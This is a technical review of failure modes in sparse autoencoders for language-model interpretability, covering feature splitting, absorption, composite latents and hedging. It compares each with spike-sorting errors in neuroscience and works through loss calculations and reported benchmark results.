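The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 4 comes from the centre and 100 from the noise. Two latents on the line between the centres can reconstruct only what lies along that line, so they leave 99 of the 100 from noise as error. A thousand directions can also reconstruct some of that remaining noise.

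This result shows that the training objective alone can favour splitting. The comparison holds for unlimited data, which rules out overfitting, and it uses an untrained random dictionary, which rules out an accident of training. Large SAEs that the team trained on the two clouds also used many latents.

A clustering program can be less prone to this. Under the score used in the earlier burst example, it would not split a neuron whose spikes vary only through noise. For 1,000 spikes, cutting the neuron's cloud in half lowers the misfit from 500 to about 180, but recording which half each spike belongs to adds 693. The SAE loss has no such term, because its L1 penalty depends on how strongly latents activate on each input and not on the size of the dictionary. A sorter that uses this score therefore splits a neuron only if its spikes change systematically, as in a burst, whereas an SAE can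 split a source that varies at random. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because noise makes up nearly all the variation in the toy data and may make up much less in a language model.

Makelov and colleagues also found a case in the language model GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, after which the model should predict the other. One component of the model records whether the correct name came first or second. SAEs trained on that component spread this binary attribute over ten or more latents. Each latent activated on a small set of sentences with the same order of names. The sets hardly overlapped, and the team could find no clear meaning in them. If the sentences with one order were divided equally among ten latents, each latent would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10 for that order, like the units of a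 badly split neuron.

Spare capacity doesn't explain the split, because the same component also represents the repeated name, and across a wide range of settings the SAEs had a reasonable latent for at most 22 of the 216 names in that role. Overfitting doesn't fully explain it either, because SAEs with different random starting points, or trained on different sentences, produced pieces that resembled one another more than chance would predict. Makelov and colleagues avoid calling the split a failure, since the order of names may not belong to the most concise description of the activations.

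### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary may also contain latents for things that a smaller one missed altogether. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) distinguished these from split latents by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error brings new information, while one that raises it represents something the smaller SAE already captured, which the reconstruction then includes twice.

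The team trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", on which the smallest SAE had an unusually large error. The team then exchanged the remaining latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Adding the new latents and exchanging the old ones both lowered the error on average, so enlarging a dictionary adds new features as well as splitting existing ones.

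Spike sorting has the same ambiguity, as with the extra neurons reported in monkey cortex using UMAP. Transplanting templates would help resolve this ambiguity less than transplanting latents, because templates compete for each spike. A second template for a neuron's late burst spikes would improve the fit even though it represents no new neuron.

Latents in larger dictionaries also activate much less often. The largest SAE had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but about 44 were active on an average token, compared with about 35 in the smallest. The average latent therefore activated on 4.6% of tokens in the smallest SAE and 0.045% in the largest.

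Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which simple splitting can't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents and describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A larger one could use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for the pair but only 1.41 for a single "blue square" latent. The larger SAE has split "blue" into three latents by shape and "square" into three by colour, and the "blue square" latent belongs to both splits. Over-splitting a neuron has no counterpart to this, because all the fragments come from one cell.

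The team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their larger SAEs to test whether narrow latents are combinations of broader ones. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 components and represented each latent with about four. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, another language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

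The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, so a latent for Einstein may include something specific to him that no list of general traits contains. The figure of four components is weak evidence of how many parts a latent has, because this type of SAE fixes the average number of active components in advance. The experiment is good evidence that many narrow latents share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of shared parts.

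### A curve covered by many latents

Some properties vary continuously, and it is unclear how many latents they should have. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such properties in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They gave the model sentences that differed only in a year, a temperature, a colour or a time of the week, and examined activations in a middle layer. The activations for days of the week lay around a circle, and those for years followed a spiral. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, which suggests that the model uses the curves.

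A latent has only one direction, so it fits one part of a circle well and the rest badly. Suppose latents point at evenly spaced positions around a circle, and only the nearest one activates, at its best strength. A point at an angle θ from that latent leaves a share sin²θ of its squared length as error. Averaged around the circle, the error is:

| Latents on the circle | Average error |
|---|---|
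| 4 | 18% |
| 7 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 1.7% |
| 28 | 0.4% |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, and there is no natural number at which to stop. The number would depend on the size of the dictionary and the SAE's error tolerance, even though seven latents would look like the days of the week and 14 like their mornings and evenings.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a curve. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the curve, and their varying strengths give the position along it. In "shattering", each latent is active on its own stretch of the curve. "Dilution" lies between the two, with many overlapping latents active in changing combinations. Five types of SAE trained on Llama all came closest to dilution. Rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies.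 On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

Bursts are the closest parallel in spike sorting. As a neuron recovers from its previous spike, its waveform passes through a continuous range of shapes, which a sorter with fixed templates can cover only in pieces. The formula of Fee and colleagues describes the simplest case, a straight line from the shape after a short rest to the shape after a long one. An SAE could cover that line with separate latents, or it could rebuild every point on it by activating two latents in varying proportions, which would be capture. A standard sorter can only use separate templates, because it counts two templates at the same moment as spikes from two neurons.

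The L1 penalty also pushes an SAE towards separate latents. To represent the point halfway between two perpendicular directions of length 1, an SAE needs a total activation of 1.00 if it combines the latents for those two directions, but only 0.71 if it uses a latent pointing straight at the midpoint. Over-splitting and feature splitting thus share two causes, which are that each element has a fixed shape or direction and that the source varies continuously.

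If splitting occurs because each latent has only one direction, grouping latents to cover several directions should reduce it. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested an SAE variant that switches latents on and off in blocks of three, so that one block can represent a whole curve. Their artificial data contained 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, all known exactly. On average, the best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variation, compared with 36% for the best latent of an ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters.

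Blocks still split some features in two, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. During training, two blocks tended to start learning the same feature at about the same time, and each then specialised in what the other missed. Jerpelea and Ananthram do not fully understand why. They reduced the problem with a "tournament", in which overlapping blocks compete for each input until one wins the feature permanently. This raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, most of the features they examined still spanned several blocks. The fixed direction of a latent is therefore an important cause of splitting, but training also causes some.

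Delescluse and Pouzat applied the same remedy to bursts by using a formula to model how each neuron's spikes shrink, but this failed when the spikes also changed shape.

### Splits that may be right

Splitting one neuron into several units is always an error, because the sorter's task is to identify which cell fired. This is true even when the split separates the early and late spikes of a burst, which differ physically in ways that may matter to an experimenter.

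A split latent may correspond to a real subcategory. Whether a base64 string decodes to ordinary text doesn't depend on the SAE, and Bricken and colleagues had not expected the model to distinguish strings that do from strings that don't. The split between letters and digits also reflects a real difference in which tokens tend to come next. The tokenizer would normally join two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is usually followed by something other than a digit, and the digit latent gave less weight to digits as the next token. Merging these latents would erase distinctions that the model makes.

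*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) goes further and treats the broad latent as the mistake. It proposes that a small dictionary has to pack several basic features, or "atoms", into one mixed latent, a "molecule". In an SAE with about 4,000 latents, one responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers, mathematical transforms and the idea of change. Splitting it resembles adding electrodes to a probe and finding that one unit was three neurons, as in the recording cited by Pedreira and colleagues.

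The theory makes a prediction that could distinguish it from Makelov and colleagues' account. When a general feature has two specific ones beneath it, an SAE with room for one latent learns a mixture of all three. With a little more room, it learns latents that each mix the general feature with a specific one, and none covers the whole family. With enough room, it learns all three separately, so a general latent should reappear. If the objective is instead using extra latents to reconstruct structureless variation, a larger dictionary should only produce more pieces.

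The "transform" latent and the order-of-names latents in GPT-2 are probably different kinds of case, but the output of one SAE isn't enough to tell them apart. A clear description of each piece is good evidence for a subcategory, and the order-of-names latents lack one. Finding similar pieces in another training run is weaker evidence, because the order-of-names latents also reappeared to some extent. The best evidence would be that each piece does something different in the model. Bricken and colleagues found narrow latents that favoured different next words, but only for a few examples in a one-layer model. Shi and colleagues require researchers who make strong claims about any feature to intervene on it and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

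### Looking for a refractory gap in latents

The refractory gap helps experimenters recognise when two units are one bursting neuron. The nearest equivalent for latents is mutual exclusion. Two latents that cover different stretches of one curve should rarely activate on the same token.

Bhalla and colleagues turned this idea into a method for grouping latents. They recorded only whether each latent was active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) and fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

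p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

p(s) is the probability of a given pattern of active and inactive latents, and each hᵢ accounts for how often latent i activates. Jᵢⱼ measures the relationship between latents i and j after accounting for all the other latents. It is positive when they tend to activate together, as in capture, and strongly negative when they exclude each other, as in shattering. The method groups latents whose Jᵢⱼ is strongly positive or strongly negative.

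This method clearly separated latents for colours, days and temperatures in a small test with three of each. A simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is, also worked. Comparing the latents' directions failed, because neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions. When applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific writing. But dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links that is hard to group, and most of the curves in Llama were diluted. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround.

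Mutual exclusion is weaker evidence than a refractory gap, for reasons that also complicate spike sorting. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and 64 active at a time, the average latent activates on about 0.2% of tokens. Two such latents would coincide by chance about four times in a million tokens, so finding no coincidences means little without many millions of tokens. Unrelated latents may also fail to coincide because their subjects rarely appear together, as with Korean text and base64. Place cells that fire in different locations cause the same confusion.

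The SAE itself can also create exclusion. A TopK SAE sets a latent to zero whenever enough others score higher, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls rank interference. This effect resembles the gap left when spike-detection software ignores the signal just after each spike.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares two dictionaries by matching their latents with optimal transport, the mathematics behind the earth mover's distance that SLAy uses. Each latent has a weight based on its average squared activation, and the penalty for moving weight between two latents is larger if they activate on different inputs. Suppose a broad latent splits into two narrow ones that never activate together and carry 70% and 30% of its squared activation. If the calculation includes only these three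 latents, it sends 70% of the broad latent's weight to one and 30% to the other, so the result shows the split directly. In a full dictionary, the other latents also affect where the weight goes, which makes the split harder to see. Even a perfect match would show only which latents replaced the broad one, not whether the broad one was correct.

Suvorikova and colleagues also analyze a measure of whether two latents have the same effect on the model. It removes each latent in turn and compares the resulting changes in the output on each input. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so two latents that never activate together always score zero, even if they affect the output in the same way. A test for merging split latents would have to compare their effects on different inputs.

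A rule for merging latents copied from SLAy might require that they have similar directions and be mutually exclusive. It would probably merge the base64 latents for letters and digits, losing a real distinction, and fail to merge latents on distant parts of the same curve.

Grouping latents recovers some of what splitting loses. On Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial data, two grouping methods raised an ordinary SAE's average recovery from 36% to 60% and 65%. When some features tended to occur together, the same methods reached only 41% and 59%, because they also joined latents from different features. Blocks stayed at 77% in both cases.

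During training, *C²R* (2026) penalizes latents that redundantly share one feature, in order to prevent splits. The penalty could also discourage a latent for a real subcategory if its direction is close to the broader latent's direction.

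## Absorption: general latents that miss cases they should cover, 2024 to 2026

When a broad latent splits cleanly, the narrower latents together cover everything it covered. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but activates on only some of the inputs it should cover, and narrower latents activate on the others instead. Finding this gap requires a list of inputs where the broad latent should activate, because the inputs where it still does all fit and so don't show what is missing.

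Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this error absorption in *A is for Absorption*, first posted in 2024. They took their list of cases a latent should cover from spelling, where the right answer is always known.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

The team worked with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They gave it a few examples, such as "tartan" starting with T, and then prompted it for the first letter of another word. They recorded the model's activations at that word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations, for each letter. If the probe for S correctly classifies a word but a latent for S does not activate on it, the latent missed information that was present in the activations.

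For each letter, the team then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. The team scored the latents by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). No SAE matched the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

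One latent in an early layer had an F1 of 0.81 for words that start with S. In an example prompt, it activated on every S word except "short". A second latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, activated there instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

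To find out whether the model used that contribution, the team set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect below 0.5. To check whether the "short" latent mattered for some other reason, the team deleted the S direction from it and repeated the test. Zeroing what was left had no significant effect.

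This result makes absorption easier to call an error than feature splitting. The model used the information that "short" starts with S to answer, yet the latent for S was inactive. Spike sorting has no counterpart to the removal test, because deleting a unit from a sorter's output does not affect the brain.

### How often latents have gaps

Measuring the absorption rate requires a rule that separates absorption from ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for capital L and one for lower-case l, and neither should be counted as missing the words that the other covers. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on a growing number of latents and counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01.

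They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the split latents, and ran the removal test on up to 200 of them per letter. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

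Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including TopK SAEs and SAEs for two other language models. In Gemma Scope, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with larger dictionaries and lower L0.

These rates probably understate absorption, because the rule does not count a word if two latents share the absorbing or the main latent is still weakly active. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the team set the thresholds by hand, gave no estimate of false positives, and tested only spelling. The test also stops working around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word no longer affects the answer. Measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes would work in every layer, but it would not show that the model uses that contribution.

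SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, has its own version of the absorption score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates it with ten words starting with S. The main latent covers seven and other latents cover the remaining three, so absorption is 30%. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that one shared direction for fruit replaces separate directions for apple, banana and pear, which is closer to over-merging.

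### Why a gap lowers the loss

The sparsity penalty can favor an SAE whose general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Let f₁ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and f₂ the direction of a child feature, such as "short". These directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the child never occurs without the parent. A share p₁₁ of inputs contain both features, and a share p₁₀ contain only the parent.

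Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent moves into the child's latent:

- parent latent: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁
- child latent: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

If an input contains only the parent, the parent latent has strength 1, the child latent has strength 0, and the SAE returns f₁. If the input contains both, the parent latent has strength 1 − δ and the child latent has strength 1. The reconstruction is then

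(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for every δ. The average penalty, before weighting by λ, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

so it falls steadily as δ rises. The table uses p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.2.

| δ | Parent latent's strength when both features occur | Average penalty | Average penalty if directions must have length 1 | Parent latent's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
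| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Because a latent counts as active at any strength above zero, recall stays at 1.00 until the last step, when it falls to two thirds. Precision is 1.00 throughout. The child latent also looks perfect, since it activates on exactly the inputs that contain the child feature.

The fourth column accounts for the fact that SAEs with an L1 penalty normally keep decoder directions at length 1. The child's direction, f₂ + δf₁, is longer than that, so once it is scaled down, the child latent must activate at √(1 + δ²) to compensate. Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty, but by less. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to represent something else.

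As Shi and colleagues note, the calculation compares only the members of one family. It does not prove that the best possible SAE would absorb or that training would find such a solution.

### Absorption in toy models

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data built from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the SAE learned the fully absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Only the co-occurrence had changed, so this is good evidence that nesting causes absorption.

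Absorption was partial when the parent feature's strength varied. A child latent that contains some of the parent's direction adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent has to make up the difference. With both features at strength 1.00, the parent latent activated at only 0.22. It fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and was off at 0.75. A real latent could therefore activate on a word in one sentence but not in another.

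Absorption also occurred when nesting was imperfect. When the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still activated on joint inputs, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. A version of TopK also showed absorption in a model with 12 features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) similarly summarises the toy-model literature as showing that ordinary SAEs can recover features under favourable conditions but absorb and split nested ones.

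### The same algebra with two neurons

The same calculation applies to a constructed spike-sorting example. Neuron A fires 3,000 spikes, and neuron B fires 1,000, each exactly 0.2 milliseconds after one of A's. The recording therefore contains 2,000 spikes from A alone and 1,000 combined waveforms, the same proportions as in the SAE example. A clustering program finds two clusters and makes a template for each, one for A and one for A plus B.

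| | Templates for A and B | Templates for A and A plus B |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes in the sorter's output | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Error left after subtraction | Noise only | Noise only |
| Precision of A's unit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall of A's unit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The wrong templates fit the recording equally well with a quarter fewer spikes, which matches the drop from 0.40 to 0.30, so a sorter that penalizes every spike would choose them. SpikeInterface would classify the result oddly, counting the combined unit as over-merged because its agreement with A is 0.33, even though it matches B perfectly. A's unit would not count as well detected.

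But the gap arises differently in the two systems. An absorbed parent latent has an encoder that points away from the child, while its decoder still points at the parent. Template matching uses the same template to find a spike and to subtract it, so A's template cannot develop an exception for joint spikes. A's unit misses them because the combined template fits better and is matched to them first.

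A real sorter would behave this way only under three conditions. The lag between the neurons would have to be nearly constant, because a change of 0.1 milliseconds shifts one spike by three samples on a Neuropixels probe, and sums at different lags spread along a curve. There would also have to be enough joint spikes to form a cluster. Finally, the program would have to keep the joint spikes, whereas the clustering method discarded them as outliers in the retinal recordings of Pillow and colleagues.

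B would also have to almost never fire on its own. Otherwise, it would get its own template, and a program could recognise the combined template as the sum of two others and delete it.

This last condition is the hardest to meet. The word "short" always starts with S, and language is full of such fixed relations, such as every dog being an animal and every Tuesday being a weekday. A neuron usually has many inputs, so even one that a neighbour strongly excites would probably fire at other times too. Two neurons could form a hierarchy by chance or through unusual wiring, but such pairs will seldom appear in spike sorting.

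### Where the missing events go

An absorbed event is still in the output, but under another element, like the late burst spikes that Saccomano and colleagues found in the wrong units. Absorption is less like other misses. When binary pursuit, the template-matching method of Pillow and colleagues, leaves out a small overlapping spike to avoid the penalty, no unit receives that spike and the fit gets worse. Absorption leaves the fit unchanged, so checking the reconstruction error would not reveal it.

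Some of these errors are also easier to repair than others. In the two-feature example, counting the parent as present whenever either latent is active restores recall to 1.00 and keeps precision at 1.00. For the two neurons, merging the units would give A all 3,000 of its spikes but leave B without a unit of its own. The correct repair counts each joint spike once for A and once for B. Misassigned burst spikes are harder to recover, because merging would also bring in the receiving unit's many spikes from other neurons.

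In a real SAE, adding the absorbing latents back would be cleaner than that but would take more work, because each one may cover only a single word. Suppose 1,000 words start with a given letter, and the main latent for that letter detects 700 of them with no false positives. Its F1 is 0.824. Adding a latent that covers ten more words raises F1 to 0.830, and recovering all 300 missing words would take 30 such latents.

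This is consistent with results from Chanin and colleagues, who trained classifiers on growing sets of latents and found that each latent beyond the main ones typically added less than 0.01 to F1. The evidence is indirect because the latents were selected for their usefulness to the classifiers, not for absorption.

The repair also requires knowing which latents to add. The correct answers are known for spelling, but there is no such list for a latent meant to detect deception, where missed cases would matter most. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for the asymmetry that absorption causes, in which the parent latent's encoder points away from the child latent and the child's decoder contains the parent's direction. This search would need no labels, although other things may cause the same asymmetry.

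### Tied encoders

If absorption depends on the encoder differing from the decoder, forcing the two to share weights should prevent it. In the δ family, the parent latent's encoder f₁ − δf₂ equals its decoder f₁ only when δ is 0. With f₁ as its encoder, the parent latent receives the same signal, 1, from f₁ alone and from f₁ + f₂, so it cannot be active on one and inactive on the other.

In toy models, tying the weights eliminated absorption, even with ten features in nine dimensions, where some directions have to overlap. Reconstruction was no longer exact in that case, because a tied encoder cannot tilt away from neighbouring features to avoid picking up their signal. A language model probably has many more overlapping features, and the toy results do not show how much worse reconstruction would be there. Tying would also offer less protection in a TopK SAE, which could still drop the parent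 latent if other latents scored higher.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and trains nested dictionaries at the same time. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the loss as a sum of reconstruction errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, for several values of m. The first latents have to do a reasonable job alone, which favours broad features.

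Suppose the parent latent is in the first group and the child latent is in a later one. On an input with both features, if the parent latent is active, the first reconstruction misses only f₂, a squared error of 1. If the parent latent is inactive, the first reconstruction misses f₁ + f₂, an error of 2. This extra error can outweigh the sparsity gained by leaving the parent latent inactive. If both latents are in the same group, absorption does not add this error.

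According to Shi and colleagues, SAEBench compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every type except Matryoshka. They caution that Matryoshka's nested design imposes a hierarchy in advance and is not evidence that the language model uses one. Martin-Linares and Ling note that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant, and that training requires more computation because it involves several reconstructions.

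### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the parent-child relation into the network instead of relying on the order of the latents. Each latent below the top level has one assigned parent and can activate only if that parent is active, so a parent cannot miss an input that its child represents. The method periodically reassigns dead child latents to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly.

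In tests on GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had much less absorption than TopK SAEs and about as little as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations better than either. With small dictionaries, they had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs. Their main drawback was that they had more dead latents.

The rule guarantees that the parent is active, but not that its activation is meaningful. In one SAE, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The political latent would count as a child of the time latent if co-occurrence were the only criterion. A parent latent that activates weakly on unrelated inputs gains measured recall but loses precision. A tree also allows each latent only one parent. The word "short" both starts with S and is an adjective, so its latent could still absorb whichever of those two features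 is not its parent.

Cao and colleagues also tested an SAE with Costa and colleagues' matching-pursuit encoder. It had the best reconstruction of all but significantly more absorption than TopK. As the example of neurons A and B suggests, this may be because a combined direction explains a joint input in one step, whereas separate directions need two. An encoder that takes the best fit first is therefore likely to use the combined direction.

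### The consistency penalty

The L1 penalty looks at one input at a time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds

ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative), and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared strengths over the batch.

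Of 1,000 inputs in the earlier proportions, 200 contain only the parent and 100 contain both features. Without absorption, the sum of the two norms is √300 + √100, or 27.3. With full absorption and directions of length 1, it rises to √200 + √200, or 28.3, while the L1 penalty falls from 400 to 341. The weight ρ² rises from 0 to 0.5 because the child's direction now contains the parent's, so the new penalty as a whole rises from 0 to 14.1.

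For a fixed weight, the sum of norms discourages absorption only above a certain level, about 41% in this example. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of the pairs with absorption in their trained SAEs were above that level.

They compared C²R with three other designs on Gemma-2-2B, training each five times with 65,536 latents. Batch TopK, the baseline, limits the average number of active latents across a batch. OrtSAE penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of how active the latents are. The output score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the real activations, with 1 being perfect.

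| SAE | Absorption | Output score | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

Matryoshka had clearly lower absorption than C²R in this test, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best. Their stronger argument is that C²R has the lowest absorption among the designs that do not harm reconstruction. Matryoshka did little harm here, since its shortfall from a perfect output score was about 6% larger than the baseline's. Doubling the weight of C²R's penalty cut its absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but also lowered its output score from 0.963 to 0.952.

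The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the variation between training runs, so much of C²R's benefit may come from pushing similar directions apart. The "short" latent in Chanin and colleagues' example had a similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe. If its similarity to the main S latent was about the same, ρ² would be roughly 0.014, and the penalty would barely have affected that pair.

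The ranking was the same on Llama-3-8B, where Matryoshka scored 0.035 and C²R 0.041. On Qwen3-8B, C²R scored lowest at 0.002, but even the baseline scored only 0.007. Absorption rates evidently depend heavily on the model and the layer, so a low rate in one SAE is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

A penalty summed over a batch might have little effect on rare features. Jin and colleagues checked the baseline SAE for this and found that rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no higher than those of common letters such as C and S. If anything, absorption rose slightly with a letter's frequency. Spike sorters, by contrast, most often miss the neurons that rarely fire.

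## Composite and dead latents compared with merged and missing neurons, 2024 to 2026

In absorption, every feature still has a latent, although the general feature's latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should. When a composite latent forms, one of the features it mixes may have no latent of its own. This can result from the sparsity penalty, a dictionary with too few latents, or a badly chosen L0.

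### One latent for a frequent pair

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till (2024) described a model with three features and an SAE with three latents. Two of the features are common and often occur together, while the third is rare. Ideally, each feature would get one latent, but the SAE can keep fewer latents active by using one for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for the two together. The rare feature then has no latent.

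Till gave no numbers, but the trade-off can be calculated if the features are assumed to be perpendicular and have strength 1. As with the blue square, a combined latent lowers the penalty for the pair, here by 0.59λ. Leaving out the rare feature adds a squared error of 1 whenever it occurs, but avoids a penalty of λ. The combined latent therefore gives the lower loss only if the pair is at least about 15 times as common as the rare feature when λ is 0.1, or about four times as common when λ is 0.3.

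A larger dictionary might not solve the problem. The two common features can occur in varying proportions, and Till expected an SAE to use extra latents for those variations before learning the rare feature. On this view, the latent that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical writing is a composite of "the" and "mathematical writing", so some split latents are also composite latents.

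Till suggested penalizing latents with similar directions, which OrtSAE later did. A reader of the post tried this on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. The reader did not report whether the composite latents had disappeared.

An experiment in *Broken Latents* (2024) produced a composite latent from independent features. Four features each occurred on 20% of inputs, and the SAE had eight latents. It learned one latent for each feature, a duplicate of one of these, and a composite latent for two of the features. When both of those features were present, only the composite latent was active. The remaining two latents died.

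The four features form six equally common pairs, so latents for two more pairs should have lowered the penalty further. The latents that could have represented those pairs died instead, which suggests that chance during training partly determines which composites appear. An SAE with a tied encoder learned exactly one latent per feature, and its other four latents died.

### Too few latents

Reconstruction error alone can also produce composite latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with fewer latents than features. They call it hedging when a latent covers two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

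Their simplest SAE had one latent to represent two perpendicular features of strength 1. The parent feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and the child feature occurred on 20% of those inputs and no others. The latent pointed mainly along the parent feature, with a component along the child feature about a quarter as large.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Of 1,000 inputs that contain the parent or are empty, 200 contain only the parent and 50 contain both features. The table gives the total squared error for two possible directions, assuming the encoder and decoder share the same one.

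| Direction of the latent | Error on the 200 inputs | Error on the 50 inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Parent plus 0.24 of the child | 10.6 | 27.6 | 38.2 |

No other direction has a lower total than the second one. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including the child doesn't make the latent active more often. When the features were only correlated, a strong penalty prevented the mixture. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. An SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features, which confirms that the shortage of latents caused the mixture.

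A sorter can make a similar mistake when it averages spikes into a template. If a fifth of neuron A's spikes overlap with a spike from neuron B at a fixed lag, and the sorter has no unit for B, A's template will include B's spike at about a fifth of its amplitude. In real recordings the lag usually varies, which spreads out and weakens B's contribution.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. An old latent that contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how much of the difference between the two copies lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

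Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred with 65,536. In a separate test, one latent was added, and it responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets.

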